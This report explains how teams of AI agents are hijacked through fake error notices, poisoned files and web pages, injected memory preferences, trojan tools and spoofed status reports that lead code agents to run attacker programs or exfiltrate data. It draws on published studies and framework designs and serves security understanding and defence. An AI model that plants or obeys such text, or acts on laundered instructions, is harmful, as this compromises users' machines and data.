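# Hijacking teams of AI agents with messages that pose as the orchestrator or a fellow agent

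## Agent teams and what it means to hijack one

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that uses tools to open web pages, read files or run programs, and uses the results to choose its next step. An agent team, which research papers mostly call a "multi-agent system", is a group of agents that share a task and exchange messages about it. In many teams, one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and decides which agent acts next. Hijacking a team means making it carry out an attacker's action instead of, or in addition to, the user's task.

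Agents in a team coordinate in ordinary language, so a status report, a request for help and a paragraph copied from a web page all reach the next agent as text. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers showed that an attacker who can insert text into these messages can sometimes steer the whole team. Often the attacker can do this through a web page, without first breaking into the user's computer.

### A harmless request, and the same request hijacked

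Suppose a user gives a team the link to a page about a town's rainfall, and asks for a summary and for the average of the twelve monthly figures on the page. The team has an orchestrator, a web agent with a browser, and a code agent that writes and runs programs. An ordinary run goes like this:

1. The orchestrator reads the request and draws up a plan: get the page, compute the average, answer the user.
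2. It instructs the web agent to open the link and report what is there.
3. The web agent opens the page and sends back a summary with the twelve figures.
4. The orchestrator reads this report, marks the first part of the plan as done, and sends the figures to the code agent.
5. The code agent writes a few lines of code, runs them and reports the average.
6. The orchestrator puts the summary and the average together and replies to the user.

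The orchestrator does not operate the browser in any of these steps, but works from the web agent's report. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, compare this to a telephone support call, in which one person has the plan and the other operates the machine. Their system splits the code agent's job between a Coder, which writes the program, and a ComputerTerminal, which runs it. The ComputerTerminal contains no language model, so it runs the Python code or shell command it receives without checking whether the program is sensible.

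Now the owner of the rainfall page adds a fake error notice, along with a short program that the reader must supposedly run to see the figures. The web agent reports the error and the program that is supposed to clear it. The orchestrator already plans to run some code and is designed to work around errors, so it passes the program to the code agent. The code agent runs the attacker's program on the user's machine, even though each agent has done roughly its job.

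*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes the same sequence for a file saved on the user's computer, such as an email attachment. The program in its example opens a reverse shell, a connection from the user's computer to the attacker's through which the attacker can type commands. Many teams run inside a container, a sealed-off environment on the host machine that protects the rest of the computer. But the passwords, calendars, emails and logged-in web sessions that the team needs for its work are inside the container too.

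Designers cannot simply remove the orchestrator's readiness to recover from errors. In a 2024 experiment with GPT-4o, Fourney and colleagues replaced their Orchestrator with a simpler one that picks the next agent but doesn't plan or track progress. Performance on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, fell by 31%.

Triedman and colleagues also give hijacking a formal definition. They treat a team as a directed graph, with the agents $A_1, \dots, A_n$ as vertices and the connections between agents as edges. A run leaves an *action trace*, the list of actions in order, where each agent's output helps to determine what happens next. With $d$ for the rainfall page, the ordinary run is, in outline,

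$$A_1^{\text{plan}} \to A_2^{\text{read}(d)} \to A_3^{\text{compute}} \to A_1^{\text{answer}}$$

A hijack replaces $d$ with an altered document $d'$, and the trace becomes

$$A_1^{\text{plan}} \to A_2^{\text{read}(d')} \to \text{attack trace}$$

Everything up to the reading step is unchanged, but the later steps include actions that the attacker specified. Triedman and colleagues add that the redirection lasts until the end of the trace. Read literally, that would exclude a run in which the team executes the attacker's program and then finishes the rainfall summary. This seems too narrow, because the program has still run, and a user who receives a correct summary has less reason to suspect anything. "Instead of, or besides" is therefore the better wording.

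### The frameworks

Few developers write the message passing themselves. Most use a framework, which is a software library that supplies the agents, a way for them to exchange messages, and a rule for which one acts next. Four frameworks appear repeatedly in the attack literature.

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft Research, describes a library for building applications out of agents that solve tasks by conversing. People and tools can join the conversation. In the library's group chat, a manager picks the next speaker, then broadcasts that speaker's reply to the other agents.

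*Magentic-One* is a ready-made team that runs on AutoGen. Besides the Orchestrator, the Coder and the ComputerTerminal, it has a WebSurfer, which operates a browser, and a FileSurfer, which opens documents in a read-only viewer.

CrewAI (*Fast and Flexible Multi-Agent Automation Framework*) is an open-source Python framework from a company of the same name. Developers give each agent a role, a goal and a backstory, and group the agents into a "crew". The crew can work through its tasks in a fixed sequence, or a manager agent can delegate the tasks and check the results. A separate feature, "flows", lets developers set the order of steps in ordinary code.

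*MetaGPT*, also open source, assigns its agents roles from a software company, such as product manager and engineer. Triedman and colleagues attacked MetaGPT, AutoGen and CrewAI.

Most of the experiments on AutoGen predate October 2025, when Microsoft introduced a successor, Agent Framework. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, Microsoft put AutoGen and its other agent toolkit, Semantic Kernel, into maintenance mode, with bug fixes and security patches but no new features. But the notice in Microsoft's *AutoGen* repository calls the framework "community managed going forward", which leaves some doubt about who will fix security holes in it.

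Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of Agent Framework on 3 April 2026 and urged AutoGen users to migrate to it. The new framework still supports AutoGen's group chat and Magentic-One patterns. In July, Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced that these patterns were stable in both Python and .NET. Its example is similar to the rainfall request. A manager agent has a researcher look up the energy use of three AI models and a coder do the arithmetic. The developer limits the number of rounds, stalls and restarts, and the manager decides everything else between the goal and the answer.

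The published attacks on AutoGen and Magentic-One therefore targeted code that Microsoft no longer extends, though it still ships the design. Attack rates measured on the old code may not hold for the new code. CrewAI is still actively developed under its own name, and its *Changelog* (2026) lists version 1.15.21 on 9 September 2026, the third release that month.

### Prompt injection, hijacking and success rates

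Prompt injection means getting a language model to follow an attacker's instructions by placing them in text the model reads. In direct prompt injection, the instructions are in the prompt, where the user's request goes. In indirect prompt injection, they are in content the agent reads during its task, such as a web page, a file or an email. Jailbreaking is different because the user attacks the model to get an answer its makers meant it to refuse, whereas the user of a hijacked team is the victim.

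Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, explains indirect injection using an order of precedence among sources. The developer's instructions should outrank the operator's, which should outrank the user's, and content from the environment should come last. Most implementations do not enforce this order. They put tool output into the model's context without marking it as low-ranking, and the model may then act on it as if it came from someone entitled to give instructions. Chu calls this failure "principal trust inversion".

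In a team, unlike with a lone agent, text can gain trust when one agent passes it to another. The web agent reads the rainfall page as environment content, which is at the bottom of Chu's ranking. When the web agent puts that text in its report, the text moves up the ranking even if the wording is unchanged, because it now comes from a fellow agent, which Chu places above the environment within the limits of the agent's role.

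Triedman and colleagues argue that hijacking is a new kind of attack. They say indirect injection targets the reasoning of a single agent, while hijacking targets the control flow, the process that decides which agent acts next and on what. They separate data, such as the summary of a page, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports, and say the attack works through the metadata. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, which released a set of demonstration attacks, treats hijacking as a variant of prompt injection. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since indirect injection describes how the attacker's text gets in and hijacking describes what the team then does. An injected passage can distort the web agent's summary without any other agent acting on it, and a corrupted agent can hijack a team without any planted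 web page.

Studies report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful under the study's own rule:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts that meet the study's rule}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

The rate in that definition depends heavily on the rule. Suppose the hijacked rainfall request is run twenty times. The web agent passes on the false error in fifteen runs, the orchestrator sends the program to the code agent in twelve, and the program executes in nine. The rate is 75%, 60% or 45%, depending on which of these steps the study counts as success.

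### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older name for what happens to the agents in the rainfall example: the "confused deputy". Norman Hardy described it in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the billing records were in the same directory. A user who wasn't allowed to change those records gave their file name as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to write over them. It had no way to tell on whose behalf it was using that permission.

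Both Triedman and colleagues and Trail of Bits apply the term to agent teams, and both speak of agents "laundering" an attacker's input. The rainfall case has two deputies in a row. The web agent cannot run code, but the orchestrator trusts it, so the page's false error gains credibility when the web agent repeats it. The orchestrator cannot run code either, but it has the authority to give work to an agent that can. Some teams have a shorter chain. In the simplest Trail of Bits demonstration, which uses Google's Agent Development Kit, the web agent hands the attacker's code to the code agent without going back to the orchestrator.

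The comparison has a limit. Hardy's compiler expected a file name in a particular slot, so a check could have compared that name with the user's permissions. A web agent's report mixes descriptions, errors and instructions in the same paragraph, with no separate slot to check, so the orchestrator's model has to distinguish them itself.

### Where the attacker stands

Attacks on agent teams differ a great deal in what the attacker must control before starting. Four positions cover most of them.

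| Position | What the attacker must already control | The rainfall request |
|---|---|---|
| In outside content | A page, file, email, image or recording that the team will open | The page contains a false error notice |
| In the user's prompt | The user's account, or text that the user will paste in | The instruction arrives along with the request |
| Inside one agent | That agent's model, standing instructions, memory or tools | The web agent reports figures and errors that the attacker chose |
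| On the channel between agents | The means to read, change or insert messages in transit | The web agent's honest report changes on its way to the orchestrator |

Attacks through outside content require the least access to the team. Triedman and colleagues assume that every agent is benign and that the attacker cannot prompt the team at all. For example, the attacker writes a post on a web forum and waits for a team to find it when someone asks for IT advice. They consider an attack through a file on the user's device to need a stronger assumption than one through a web page, because someone has to get the file there, though an email attachment is enough.

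When an attack arrives in the user's prompt, the attacker may be the user, such as a customer typing into a company's support system. The user can also pass on an attacker's text without knowing it. One of the Trail of Bits demonstrations hides an instruction in a link, after the hash sign. A user who copies the link into a request puts the instruction in the prompt, where a filter that inspects only downloaded pages will miss it.

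An attacker can compromise an agent in several ways. Chu lists six classes of actor that a deployment may wrongly assume are honest. Three of them, the developer, the operator and the supplier of outside components, can corrupt an agent before it starts work. Trail of Bits shows a more ordinary method, a tool with a reassuring name that supposedly makes search results safe to read but inserts the attacker's instructions when certain content appears.

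An attacker can also move from one position to another. In another Trail of Bits demonstration, a web page gets the web agent to store a false user preference for passing any code it finds to the code agent without asking. When the user later sends the team to a page about birds, the web agent follows that preference. The attack began in outside content but now, in effect, comes from inside the agent, because the instruction is stored in the agent's memory.

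In many current teams, the channel is the hardest position for an attacker to gain. When all the agents run within one program, their messages never cross a network, and an attacker who can alter them probably controls the program already. In its migration guide for AutoGen users, Microsoft describes Agent Framework as focused on this single-process arrangement, with distributed execution planned. The channel matters more where agents run on separate machines, or belong to different organisations and communicate through a shared protocol such as A2A (Agent-to-Agent).

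### Two senses of impersonation

Impersonation is text that a reader wrongly believes a trusted agent or person wrote. The term covers two situations that need different remedies.

In the strict sense, posing means falsely stating who is speaking by forging a name or a role. An attacker on the channel can put the orchestrator's name in a message's sender field, a corrupted web agent can sign its request as the orchestrator, and a web page can contain a line presented as an order from the orchestrator or the system's administrator.

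The looser sense involves no forged name. The false error on the rainfall page does not mention any agent. The web agent repeats the error in a genuine report under its own name, and the orchestrator treats it as a colleague's finding. The report does not show that the words came from the page.

Chu lists digital signatures on messages among the measures for coordination between agents. Signatures would expose a forged sender field, provided that the attacker does not hold the agent's key. They would not catch the rainfall page, because the web agent would validly sign its own report, including the error notice. They also would not catch a line on a web page that poses as the orchestrator, once the web agent has copied it into its own message. To catch either, a team has to track where a passage came from as well as which agent sent it last.

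## How frameworks record who said what and choose the next speaker

AutoGen records which agent sent each message. Microsoft's reference page for the library's message types, *autogen_agentchat.messages*, lists the sender's name as a required field, separate from the text. A sentence on a web page cannot change that field, even if it contains an agent's name. But by the time another agent's model reads the message, the name may have become part of the text, and the step that picks the next agent usually depends on the text too.

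### What an agent's model receives

A program that calls a chat model sends it a list of messages, each with a role. The system role (OpenAI now prefers "developer") is for the developer's standing instructions, the user role is for the person making the request, and the assistant role is for the model's own earlier replies. Most providers add a role for the results of tools the model called. Providers designed these roles for one person talking to one model, so none of them is meant for messages from another agent.

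AutoGen passes messages from fellow agents to the model in the user role. In Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_core.models._types*, a comment describes the user message as input from end users or a "catch-all for data provided to the model". Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.messages* includes the code that converts an agent's message into a user message. Another file in the AutoGen repository, for an agent that runs a smaller team inside itself, also passes everything the inner agents wrote to the model as user messages, but it passes the outer agent's instruction as a system message.

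The next model therefore receives the user's request and the web agent's report about the rainfall page in the same chat role. Chu's order of precedence places a user far above a web page, but the chat role does not distinguish between them.

The sender's name could separate them. It has its own field beside the text, but the code that converts the message into a particular model provider's format determines whether the model sees it. Even if the model sees the name, the name applies to the whole message, including the web agent's remarks, the twelve figures and any notice the agent copied from the page.

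Microsoft's newer Agent Framework has a similar design. Each agent has its own session, a private copy of the conversation. After every turn, the orchestrator sends the reply to all the other agents, so each agent's copy holds the full history before it acts again. Microsoft explains in its guide to group chats that the copies are separate because different kinds of agent store their sessions differently. Since the copies have the same contents, they don't isolate the agents from one another. In a sample in the guide, the agents' replies count as assistant messages, and each message has an author name.

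Other designs pass on less. In Magentic-One, according to *AgentX* (2025), which compares several ways of organising agents, an agent sends the next one its reflection on its tool results rather than its entire context. Every agent also gets the orchestrator's fact sheet and plan. Microsoft engineers described a stricter design in 2026, in which a coordinator puts a summary of the conversation into each request and the receiving agent has no access to stored history. The coordinator then controls exactly what each agent sees, but the messages are larger. This design keeps a stray passage away from agents that don't need it, but a passage that gets into the summary arrives as part of the coordinator's own request.

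### When a tool result looks like a message

Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*, a tutorial for AutoGen, prints the full record of a harmless run. A planning agent, a web search agent and a data analyst answer a question about basketball statistics. When the search agent looks something up, the record gains three entries:

1. The search agent's request to run the search tool.
2. The tool's result, with an identifier that ties it to the request.
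3. A chat message from the search agent to the team, whose text is the tool's result, word for word.

AutoGen calls the first two entries events, and Microsoft says in its *autogen_agentchat.messages* reference that events should not be used for communication between agents. Only the third entry goes to the team. An AutoGen assistant returns a tool's output as its own response unless the developer changes a setting.

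In the program's log, the third entry still has the type "tool call summary", whereas the planner's instructions have the type "text message". But the user message that a model receives has fields for the text, the sender and its own type, and none for the type recorded in the log. The data analyst's model therefore gets the planner's sentences and the search tool's output in the same form.

Microsoft offers a setting that makes the agent reflect on a tool's output and reply in its own words, and recommends it for tools that don't return well-formed language. The reply might leave out an irrelevant passage, but the origin of whatever it keeps is harder to trace because the agent's model wrote the reply.

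The problem gets worse if the framework flattens the history, pasting all the messages into a single block of text, because names and boundaries between messages then have to be text as well. Suppose nobody is attacking the team, and the rainfall figures are on the site of a weather club that also publishes its meeting minutes there. One club member has the title of planner, and the team happens to have an agent called Planner. The web agent's tool returns the whole page, and the framework marks each message with the sender's name and a colon, as in the script of a play.

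| Line in the flattened history | Who wrote the words |
|---|---|
| Planner: Get the monthly rainfall figures from the club's page. | The Planner agent |
| Web agent: Monthly rainfall in millimetres: January 61, February 48, and so on. | The club, in its table of figures |
| Planner: Please round everything to whole centimetres. | A club member, in the minutes further down the page |
| Planner: Code agent, compute the average. | The Planner agent |

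The framework supplied the names at the start of three of these lines, but the name on the line about centimetres came from the page. If the messages had stayed separate, that line would appear inside the web agent's message, under the web agent's name. In the flattened version, the model can only use a line's meaning to tell who wrote it, and a planner might plausibly ask for rounded figures. So the code agent may well turn 61 millimetres into 6 centimetres before it computes the average.

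The basketball run has a related ambiguity. Microsoft's sample instructions tell the planning agent to assign work by writing an agent's name, a colon and a task. A line that begins with the search agent's name can therefore be an order to that agent, but in a history laid out like a script, the same line would be read as something the agent wrote.

### Fixed order

AutoGen's Round-Robin team has the agents take turns in an order that the developer sets, so the next speaker depends only on a count. With $n$ agents numbered from 0, and $r$ turns already taken,

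$$\text{next speaker} = A_{r \bmod n}$$

If a web agent (0), a code agent (1) and a writer (2) take turns in that order, the code agent acts on the second, fifth and eighth turns. Microsoft calculates the next speaker this way in *Group Chat*, a sample for AutoGen, and in the guide to Agent Framework.

Speaker selection takes a number as input and returns a name, so nothing on a web page can change the order. An attacker may not need to change it, because the code agent gets its turn anyway, and by then the page's text is in its history.

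Microsoft's 2023 paper on AutoGen describes an even shorter cycle between two agents. Each agent automatically replies to the sender of any message it receives, until a stopping condition is met. No separate module controls the exchange. In a typical pair, an assistant writes code and a "user proxy" answers on the human's behalf. If the human types something, the proxy passes it on. Otherwise, the proxy runs any code in the assistant's message.

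Text can still affect when a fixed-order conversation ends. The manager in the AutoGen sample checks whether the sender field reads "Editor" and the text contains the word "APPROVE". A web page cannot pass the sender check by itself, but an editor agent that quotes a page containing "APPROVE" can pass both checks. A sample manager in the Agent Framework guide ends the chat when the reviewer's last message contains "approve" in upper or lower case, so a reviewer that writes "I do not approve" also ends the chat. The basketball tutorial stops on a particular word without specifying a sender. Developers do copy teaching examples like these, though a careful developer would write a stricter check.

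### A model that reads the history

In AutoGen's Selector team, a language model picks the next agent. It receives the agents' names and descriptions and the conversation so far, and returns one name. The program then calls that agent, broadcasts its reply to the others, and checks whether the conversation should end. If not, the model picks again. By default, the same agent cannot act twice in a row.

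The default prompt, which Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams* reproduces, describes the task as a role-playing game. It lists the available roles, tells the model to read the conversation and choose the next role, inserts the history as text, and then repeats the instruction. The role-playing goes back to the 2023 paper, in which Microsoft compared a role-playing prompt with a purely task-based one on 12 hand-written tasks. The role-playing prompt often led to more successes and fewer model calls. This small pilot study measured how well teams work and didn't test histories containing hostile text.

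An older version of the group chat kept the instructions apart from the conversation. The documentation for AG2, an independent continuation of AutoGen's code, describes a selection message placed before the conversation and a second prompt placed after it. The older version also took some decisions away from the model. If a message suggested a function call, Microsoft's group chat manager could choose the next speaker from the agents that had that function.

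An outsider who controls a web page can get text into the history, which includes whatever the web agent brought back, but cannot edit the agents' names or descriptions, which the developer wrote. That text can affect the choice of next speaker without naming an agent. For example, if the latest report mentions that the figures need converting, the code agent becomes the sensible choice, and selection works the same way when the report is honest.

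Developers can replace the model that chooses the next speaker with a function. Whether a message's wording can affect the choice then depends on what the function checks. One function in the AutoGen tutorial checks only the sender field and chooses the planning agent if it did not send the last message, so the wording of a report cannot change that step. After the planning agent's turn, however, the function returns the choice to the model, and by then the planning agent has read the report.

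A sample in the Agent Framework guide instead switches from a researcher to a writer once the researcher's message contains the words "I have finished". The check on the author's name is sound, but a researcher that quotes a web page containing those words would trigger the switch before it had finished. The framework also lets developers have a full agent, with its own tools, choose the next speaker. That agent reads the same shared history.

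### Hand-off by the current agent

In AutoGen's Swarm team, the active agent, rather than a separate selector, decides when to hand off the conversation and to which agent. Mintlify's *multi agent workflows*, a copy of AutoGen's documentation, describes these agents as handing off to one another based on context. An agent requests a handoff with a "handoff message", a type that AutoGen keeps distinct from ordinary text. Agent Framework also has a handoff pattern, in which agents transfer control directly, and Microsoft declared it stable in July 2026.

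Because hand-offs have a distinct type, the program treats a web page's sentence about handing over to the code agent as text, not as a hand-off. To trigger a hand-off, the attacker has to get the current agent's model to issue one.

In a Swarm, the web agent chooses the next speaker, even though it is the agent most exposed to the web page. It can hand the conversation straight to the code agent, whereas in a Selector team another model at least reads the web agent's report before the code agent acts.

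AG2 also lets a tool choose the next agent. The tool can return a typed value with the target's name and a reason, and the framework looks up that participant and records it as the next recipient. The returned value overrides any fixed rule the developer has written for that tool. Letting a tool choose is safe as long as its own code computes the target. A tool that takes the target from a downloaded file or an incoming email would let an outsider choose the next agent without persuading any model.

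### Magentic-One's two ledgers

Magentic-One's orchestrator makes its choice with the help of two written records. The task ledger holds facts, guesses and a plan, and the progress ledger holds the orchestrator's assessment of the current round. Fourney and colleagues describe the procedure as two loops, one inside the other:

1. Before any other agent acts, the orchestrator sorts what it has into facts that are given or verified, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses.
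2. It reads the description of each team member and writes a plan in ordinary language, with an agent assigned to each step.
3. In each round, it answers five questions. Is the request fully satisfied? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which agent should act next? What should that agent do?
4. The chosen agent carries out the instruction and reports back.
5. If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, a counter goes up by one. Once the counter passes a limit, which was two in the 2024 experiments, the orchestrator considers what went wrong and what it has learned. It then updates the facts and the plan, and all agents clear their contexts.
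6. When the request is satisfied or the team runs out of attempts or time, the orchestrator reviews the transcript and the ledger and writes an answer.

For the rainfall request, the orchestrator's answers in the first round would be no, no, yes, the web agent, and "open the link and report the monthly figures". It bases these answers on the task ledger and the current conversation.

The orchestrator writes the first plan before any agent opens a web page, so the plan is fairly safe from hostile pages, though an attacker who got text into the user's prompt could still affect it. From the second round on, every answer in the progress ledger depends partly on reports about outside content. The plan does little to constrain the orchestrator, because Fourney and colleagues treat it as a hint that the orchestrator and the other agents need not follow exactly.

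Replanning can also spread a false statement from the page to all the agents. It clears their contexts, including the web agent's memory of the page, but keeps the task ledger, which the orchestrator has just updated with what it learned from the failed attempt. If the orchestrator recorded the false statement there as a verified fact, every agent receives it in the new fact sheet, without the page it came from.

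Microsoft has kept most of this in Agent Framework. Its guide to the Magentic pattern lists the same five items in the progress ledger. The standard manager uses fixed prompts from the 2024 paper unless a developer supplies others. The guide's basic example allows ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. Developers now bring their own agents instead of using the original four, and Microsoft cautions that nobody has tested how well the pattern performs outside the original design.

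The guide also describes an optional review in which a person approves the plan or sends it back with comments. Review is off by default in Python and on by default in .NET, although the basic .NET example turns it off so that it can run without interruption. The reviewer sees the initial plan, which outside content has usually not affected yet, and any new plan that follows a stall. The individual instructions in the progress ledger go to the agents without this review, so the reviewer would never see an attack that works within a single round, before the team stalls.

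### CrewAI's delegation tool

In CrewAI, an agent gives work to a coworker through an ordinary tool call. CrewAI's *Collaboration* describes two tools that an agent gets when the developer enables delegation, one for assigning a task and one for asking a question. Both take three text inputs: the task or question, some context, and the name of the coworker who should receive it.

The coworker's name determines who acts next. The delegating agent's model writes all three arguments after reading whatever is in its context. The "context" argument is probably the attacker's best opening, because a thorough agent fills it with whatever its colleague might need, such as an error message and the text around it. Neither tool has an argument for the source of the context, so a passage from the rainfall page would go into the same field as a remark by the user.

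Crews can also pass text between agents without delegation. If a developer lists a research task as the context of a writing task, the writer receives the researcher's output. The program fixes the order and the recipient, so an attacker can influence only the content, much as in a Round-Robin team.

In CrewAI's example of a crew with a manager agent, only the manager can delegate. CrewAI presents this as a way to stop agents from repeatedly passing work back and forth, but it also helps security, because a web agent that cannot delegate cannot send work directly to the code agent. It has to go through the manager, as in Magentic-One, and the manager still has to decide whether to trust the web agent's report.

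CrewAI's suggestion for monitoring is weaker. Its sample function searches an agent's raw output for the name of the delegation tool and prints a notice when the name appears. An agent that only quoted CrewAI's documentation would also trigger the notice.

### Data, metadata and false status reports

In Triedman and colleagues' terms, the twelve rainfall figures are data, and "the page loaded" and "two months are missing" are metadata. The orchestrator uses metadata to choose the next action, so metadata can redirect a team even when the main output is well protected.

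The distinction is useful, but frameworks store two kinds of information that could count as metadata. The program itself generates the first kind, such as the sender field, the message type, the number of turns and the identifier on a tool result. A page cannot write to these. The second kind is prose in the body of a message, and it includes most of the status reports that Triedman and colleagues have in mind. "Two months are missing" is stored in the same field as "January 61", and only the meaning of the words distinguishes a report on the work from a result of it.

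For that reason, an attacker can use a false status report without forging a name. Suppose the rainfall page has an out-of-date notice that the figures have moved to the club's archive. The web agent reports this under its own name. The orchestrator concludes that the request is not satisfied, names the web agent again, and instructs it to open the archive. The notice has changed the team's next action, although it gives no order, mentions no agent, and leaves every label in the record correct. An attacker's false error notice works the same way, but leads the team to a harmful program.

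According to the 2023 paper, AutoGen's default system message tells the assistant to fix the error and generate the code again if a result indicates that something went wrong. An assistant that reacts to a false error is therefore following the developer's prompt, which does not distinguish an error raised by the computer from one described on a web page.

One remedy is to record task status outside the conversation. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), which describes a team of agents for mathematical research, uses a task ledger with four fixed fields: an identifier, the task, its owner and its status. The orchestrator queries this ledger instead of reconstructing progress from the chat. Automated checks verify that the fields are complete and consistent, for example that every pending task has an owner. The paper presents this as a way to stop agents from fabricating progress in vague language.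 The fixed fields do make it harder to slip a status report into a paragraph of findings, which Magentic-One's free-text ledger allows. But the checks don't test whether an entry is true, so a web agent that believed the false error on the rainfall page could enter the task as blocked, and the entry would pass.

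## Files and web pages that pose as an agent's report

Triedman and colleagues at Cornell Tech measured how often a false status report leads a team of agents to run an attacker's program. They put the attack in outside content such as files, web pages and images, and did not tamper with any agent. They then gave the team a harmless request that involved opening the content and counted the runs in which the attacker's code would have executed. When Magentic-One used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a malicious file on the user's computer succeeded in 97% of runs.

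### From a false error to running code

Suppose the town's rainfall figures arrive as an email attachment. The user saves it and asks a team what it contains. The team has an orchestrator, a file agent with a read-only viewer, and a code agent. The attachment is really a program that also contains a fake error message. The attack then goes like this:

1. The orchestrator tells the file agent to open the attachment.
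2. The viewer opens it normally and shows the text, which looks like an error message. It claims that the viewer cannot display the contents and that someone has to run the file to see them.
3. The file agent takes this for the result of its own attempt. It tells the orchestrator that there was an error and how to get past it.
4. The orchestrator, which works from the report and not from the file, concludes that the step has failed and looks for an agent that can fix the problem.
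5. It sends the file to the code agent, which runs it.

The false error differs from a real one in a way that the viewer's software could detect, but the difference can disappear before the orchestrator has to make its decision:

| | Real error | False error |
|---|---|---|
| What the viewer does | Fails to open the file | Opens the file and returns its text |
| Who wrote the error message | The viewer's programmers | The attacker |
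| What the file agent reports | "I could not read the file" | "I could not read the file" |

The attacker doesn't need to see inside the team. *Agent System Orchestration Hijack*, an entry in the security company Promptfoo's database of attacks, lists the required access as black-box, meaning that the attacker can use the system but not inspect it. An attacker who plants a file doesn't even need to use the system, and only has to guess that someone will ask a team to open the file and that one of the agents can run code. Testing the wording on a similar team would still help, and anyone can download AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT to build one.

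### The redirected action trace

Triedman and colleagues' definition of hijacking as a redirected action trace also fits the file attack. Let $A_1$ be the orchestrator, $A_2$ the file agent and $A_3$ the code agent. With an honest attachment, the orchestrator would answer the user as soon as it had the file agent's report. With the attacker's file $f'$, the trace is

$$A_1^{\text{plan}} \to A_2^{\text{read}(f')} \to A_1^{\text{assign}(f')} \to A_3^{\text{run}(f')}$$

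The last two steps are the attack. The code agent had no part in the user's request, but now it has the final turn.

Outside content can affect every step after the team reads it. Teams tend to look things up first, which exposes most of the run.

The definition concerns actions and does not require any agent to adopt the attacker's goal. The orchestrator may still be trying to find out what the attachment contains when it assigns the file to the code agent.

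### How the experiment worked

Triedman and colleagues tested three frameworks. They used the Magentic-One, Selector and Round-Robin teams in AutoGen and the default orchestrator in CrewAI. In MetaGPT, they used Data Interpreter, which plans and writes code for data analysis. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, or on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro or Gemini 1.5 Flash. All four models date from 2024, so the results don't directly show how a team built on a 2026 model would behave.

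To avoid depending on a single phrase, the researchers wrote the false error in three styles and the user's request in two wordings. They ran each combination ten times, so each combination of model and team has

$$3 \times 2 \times 10 = 60 \text{ runs.}$$

A run counted as a success if the attacker's program would have executed. This is stricter than counting every run in which the orchestrator treats the error as real, and it is close to what a victim would care about.

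A rate of 97% over 60 runs means 58 successes and two failures. Even if both failures fell on the same combination of error style and request, that combination worked in eight of its ten runs, so GPT-4o under Magentic-One was vulnerable to all six combinations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 89% to 99%. But the six combinations all came from the same researchers and are a small sample of what attackers might write and users might ask.

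A middling rate is harder to interpret. A result of 58% could mean that every combination works slightly more than half the time, or that some nearly always work and others nearly always fail. An attacker would much prefer the second case, because they could drop the wording that fails.

Some of the paper's printed averages do not match its per-model results, so the rates for individual models are the safer ones to quote.

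### What the older attacks were asking for

The researchers also gave the teams openly malicious requests, and files with injection texts from earlier research. For GPT-4o, the results were:

| How the attack reached the team | Runs in which the code would have executed |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 0%, with refusals in 72% of runs |
| Earlier injection templates | Near zero |
| False error in a local file, Magentic-One | 97% |

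The success rate in the first row is zero, but the team refused in only 72% of runs. In the other 28%, it did not refuse, and the code still did not run. A low success rate therefore does not always mean a high refusal rate, since a team can also be safe in a test because it failed to do the job.

Triedman and colleagues conclude that their attack works even when individual agents are not susceptible to direct or indirect prompt injection. The 97% result is striking, but the comparison supports a narrower conclusion.

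The older and newer texts differ in both the disguise and the requested action, so either may explain the gap between near zero and 97%. A model might reject an instruction that describes a harmful act but run a file when the message doesn't describe what the file does. To isolate the effect of the false error, an experimenter would have to request the same action in both texts.

The older templates may also have been weak. NIST, the US standards agency, tested attacks on AgentDojo, a collection of office-type tasks in which a single agent encounters hostile text in its data. Against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the strongest of AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack written for the test succeeded 81% of the time. An agent that resists well-known attacks may therefore still be quite susceptible to injection in general.

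*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a more recent test of single agents, a contest run by the security company Gray Swan. In it, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 frontier models through content the agents read. Attackers succeeded some of the time against every model. This shows that a near-zero result for old templates is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve, though it doesn't show that the false-error attack still works on current teams.

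GPT-4o resisted the direct requests and templates that the study tested, but the false error worked against a team built on it. The comparison with older templates doesn't show whether GPT-4o working alone would have resisted the false error.

### Web pages, images and stolen data

Attacks from the web were less reliable than the local file, but with GPT-4o they still led to code execution in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the orchestrator. Across the whole study, some combinations of model and orchestrator reached a rate of 100%.

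A single malicious web page and an image both gave weaker results than a local file. One likely reason is that a local file can be both the message and the program. The orchestrator only has to pass along the file's name, and the code agent can run it directly. With a web page, some agent first has to save or copy the code. With an image, a model has to read the program from the picture, and a single wrong character can stop it from running.

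If that is the reason, the lower rates are weak evidence of whether the team believed the false error. The study counts a run as a failed attack if the code agent mistypes the program, even when the orchestrator is completely deceived. A better model might copy the program correctly, which would raise the attack's success rate even if the team were no more easily deceived.

The researchers also tested data theft, using CrewAI. A container does not prevent it, because the team's working data is inside the container. The program only has to read a file and send the contents to an outside address. Teams do both in ordinary work, so blocking these actions entirely would also block many legitimate tasks.

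Stronger isolation between the container and the host helps against code that tries to escape to the host. To prevent data theft from the container, the developer has to instead restrict which outside addresses the container can contact, or keep sensitive data out of it.

### When one agent objects

In some runs, an agent recognised the danger and refused or gave a warning, but the team executed the code anyway. Triedman and colleagues print transcripts of individual runs like this, which show that it can happen but not how often.

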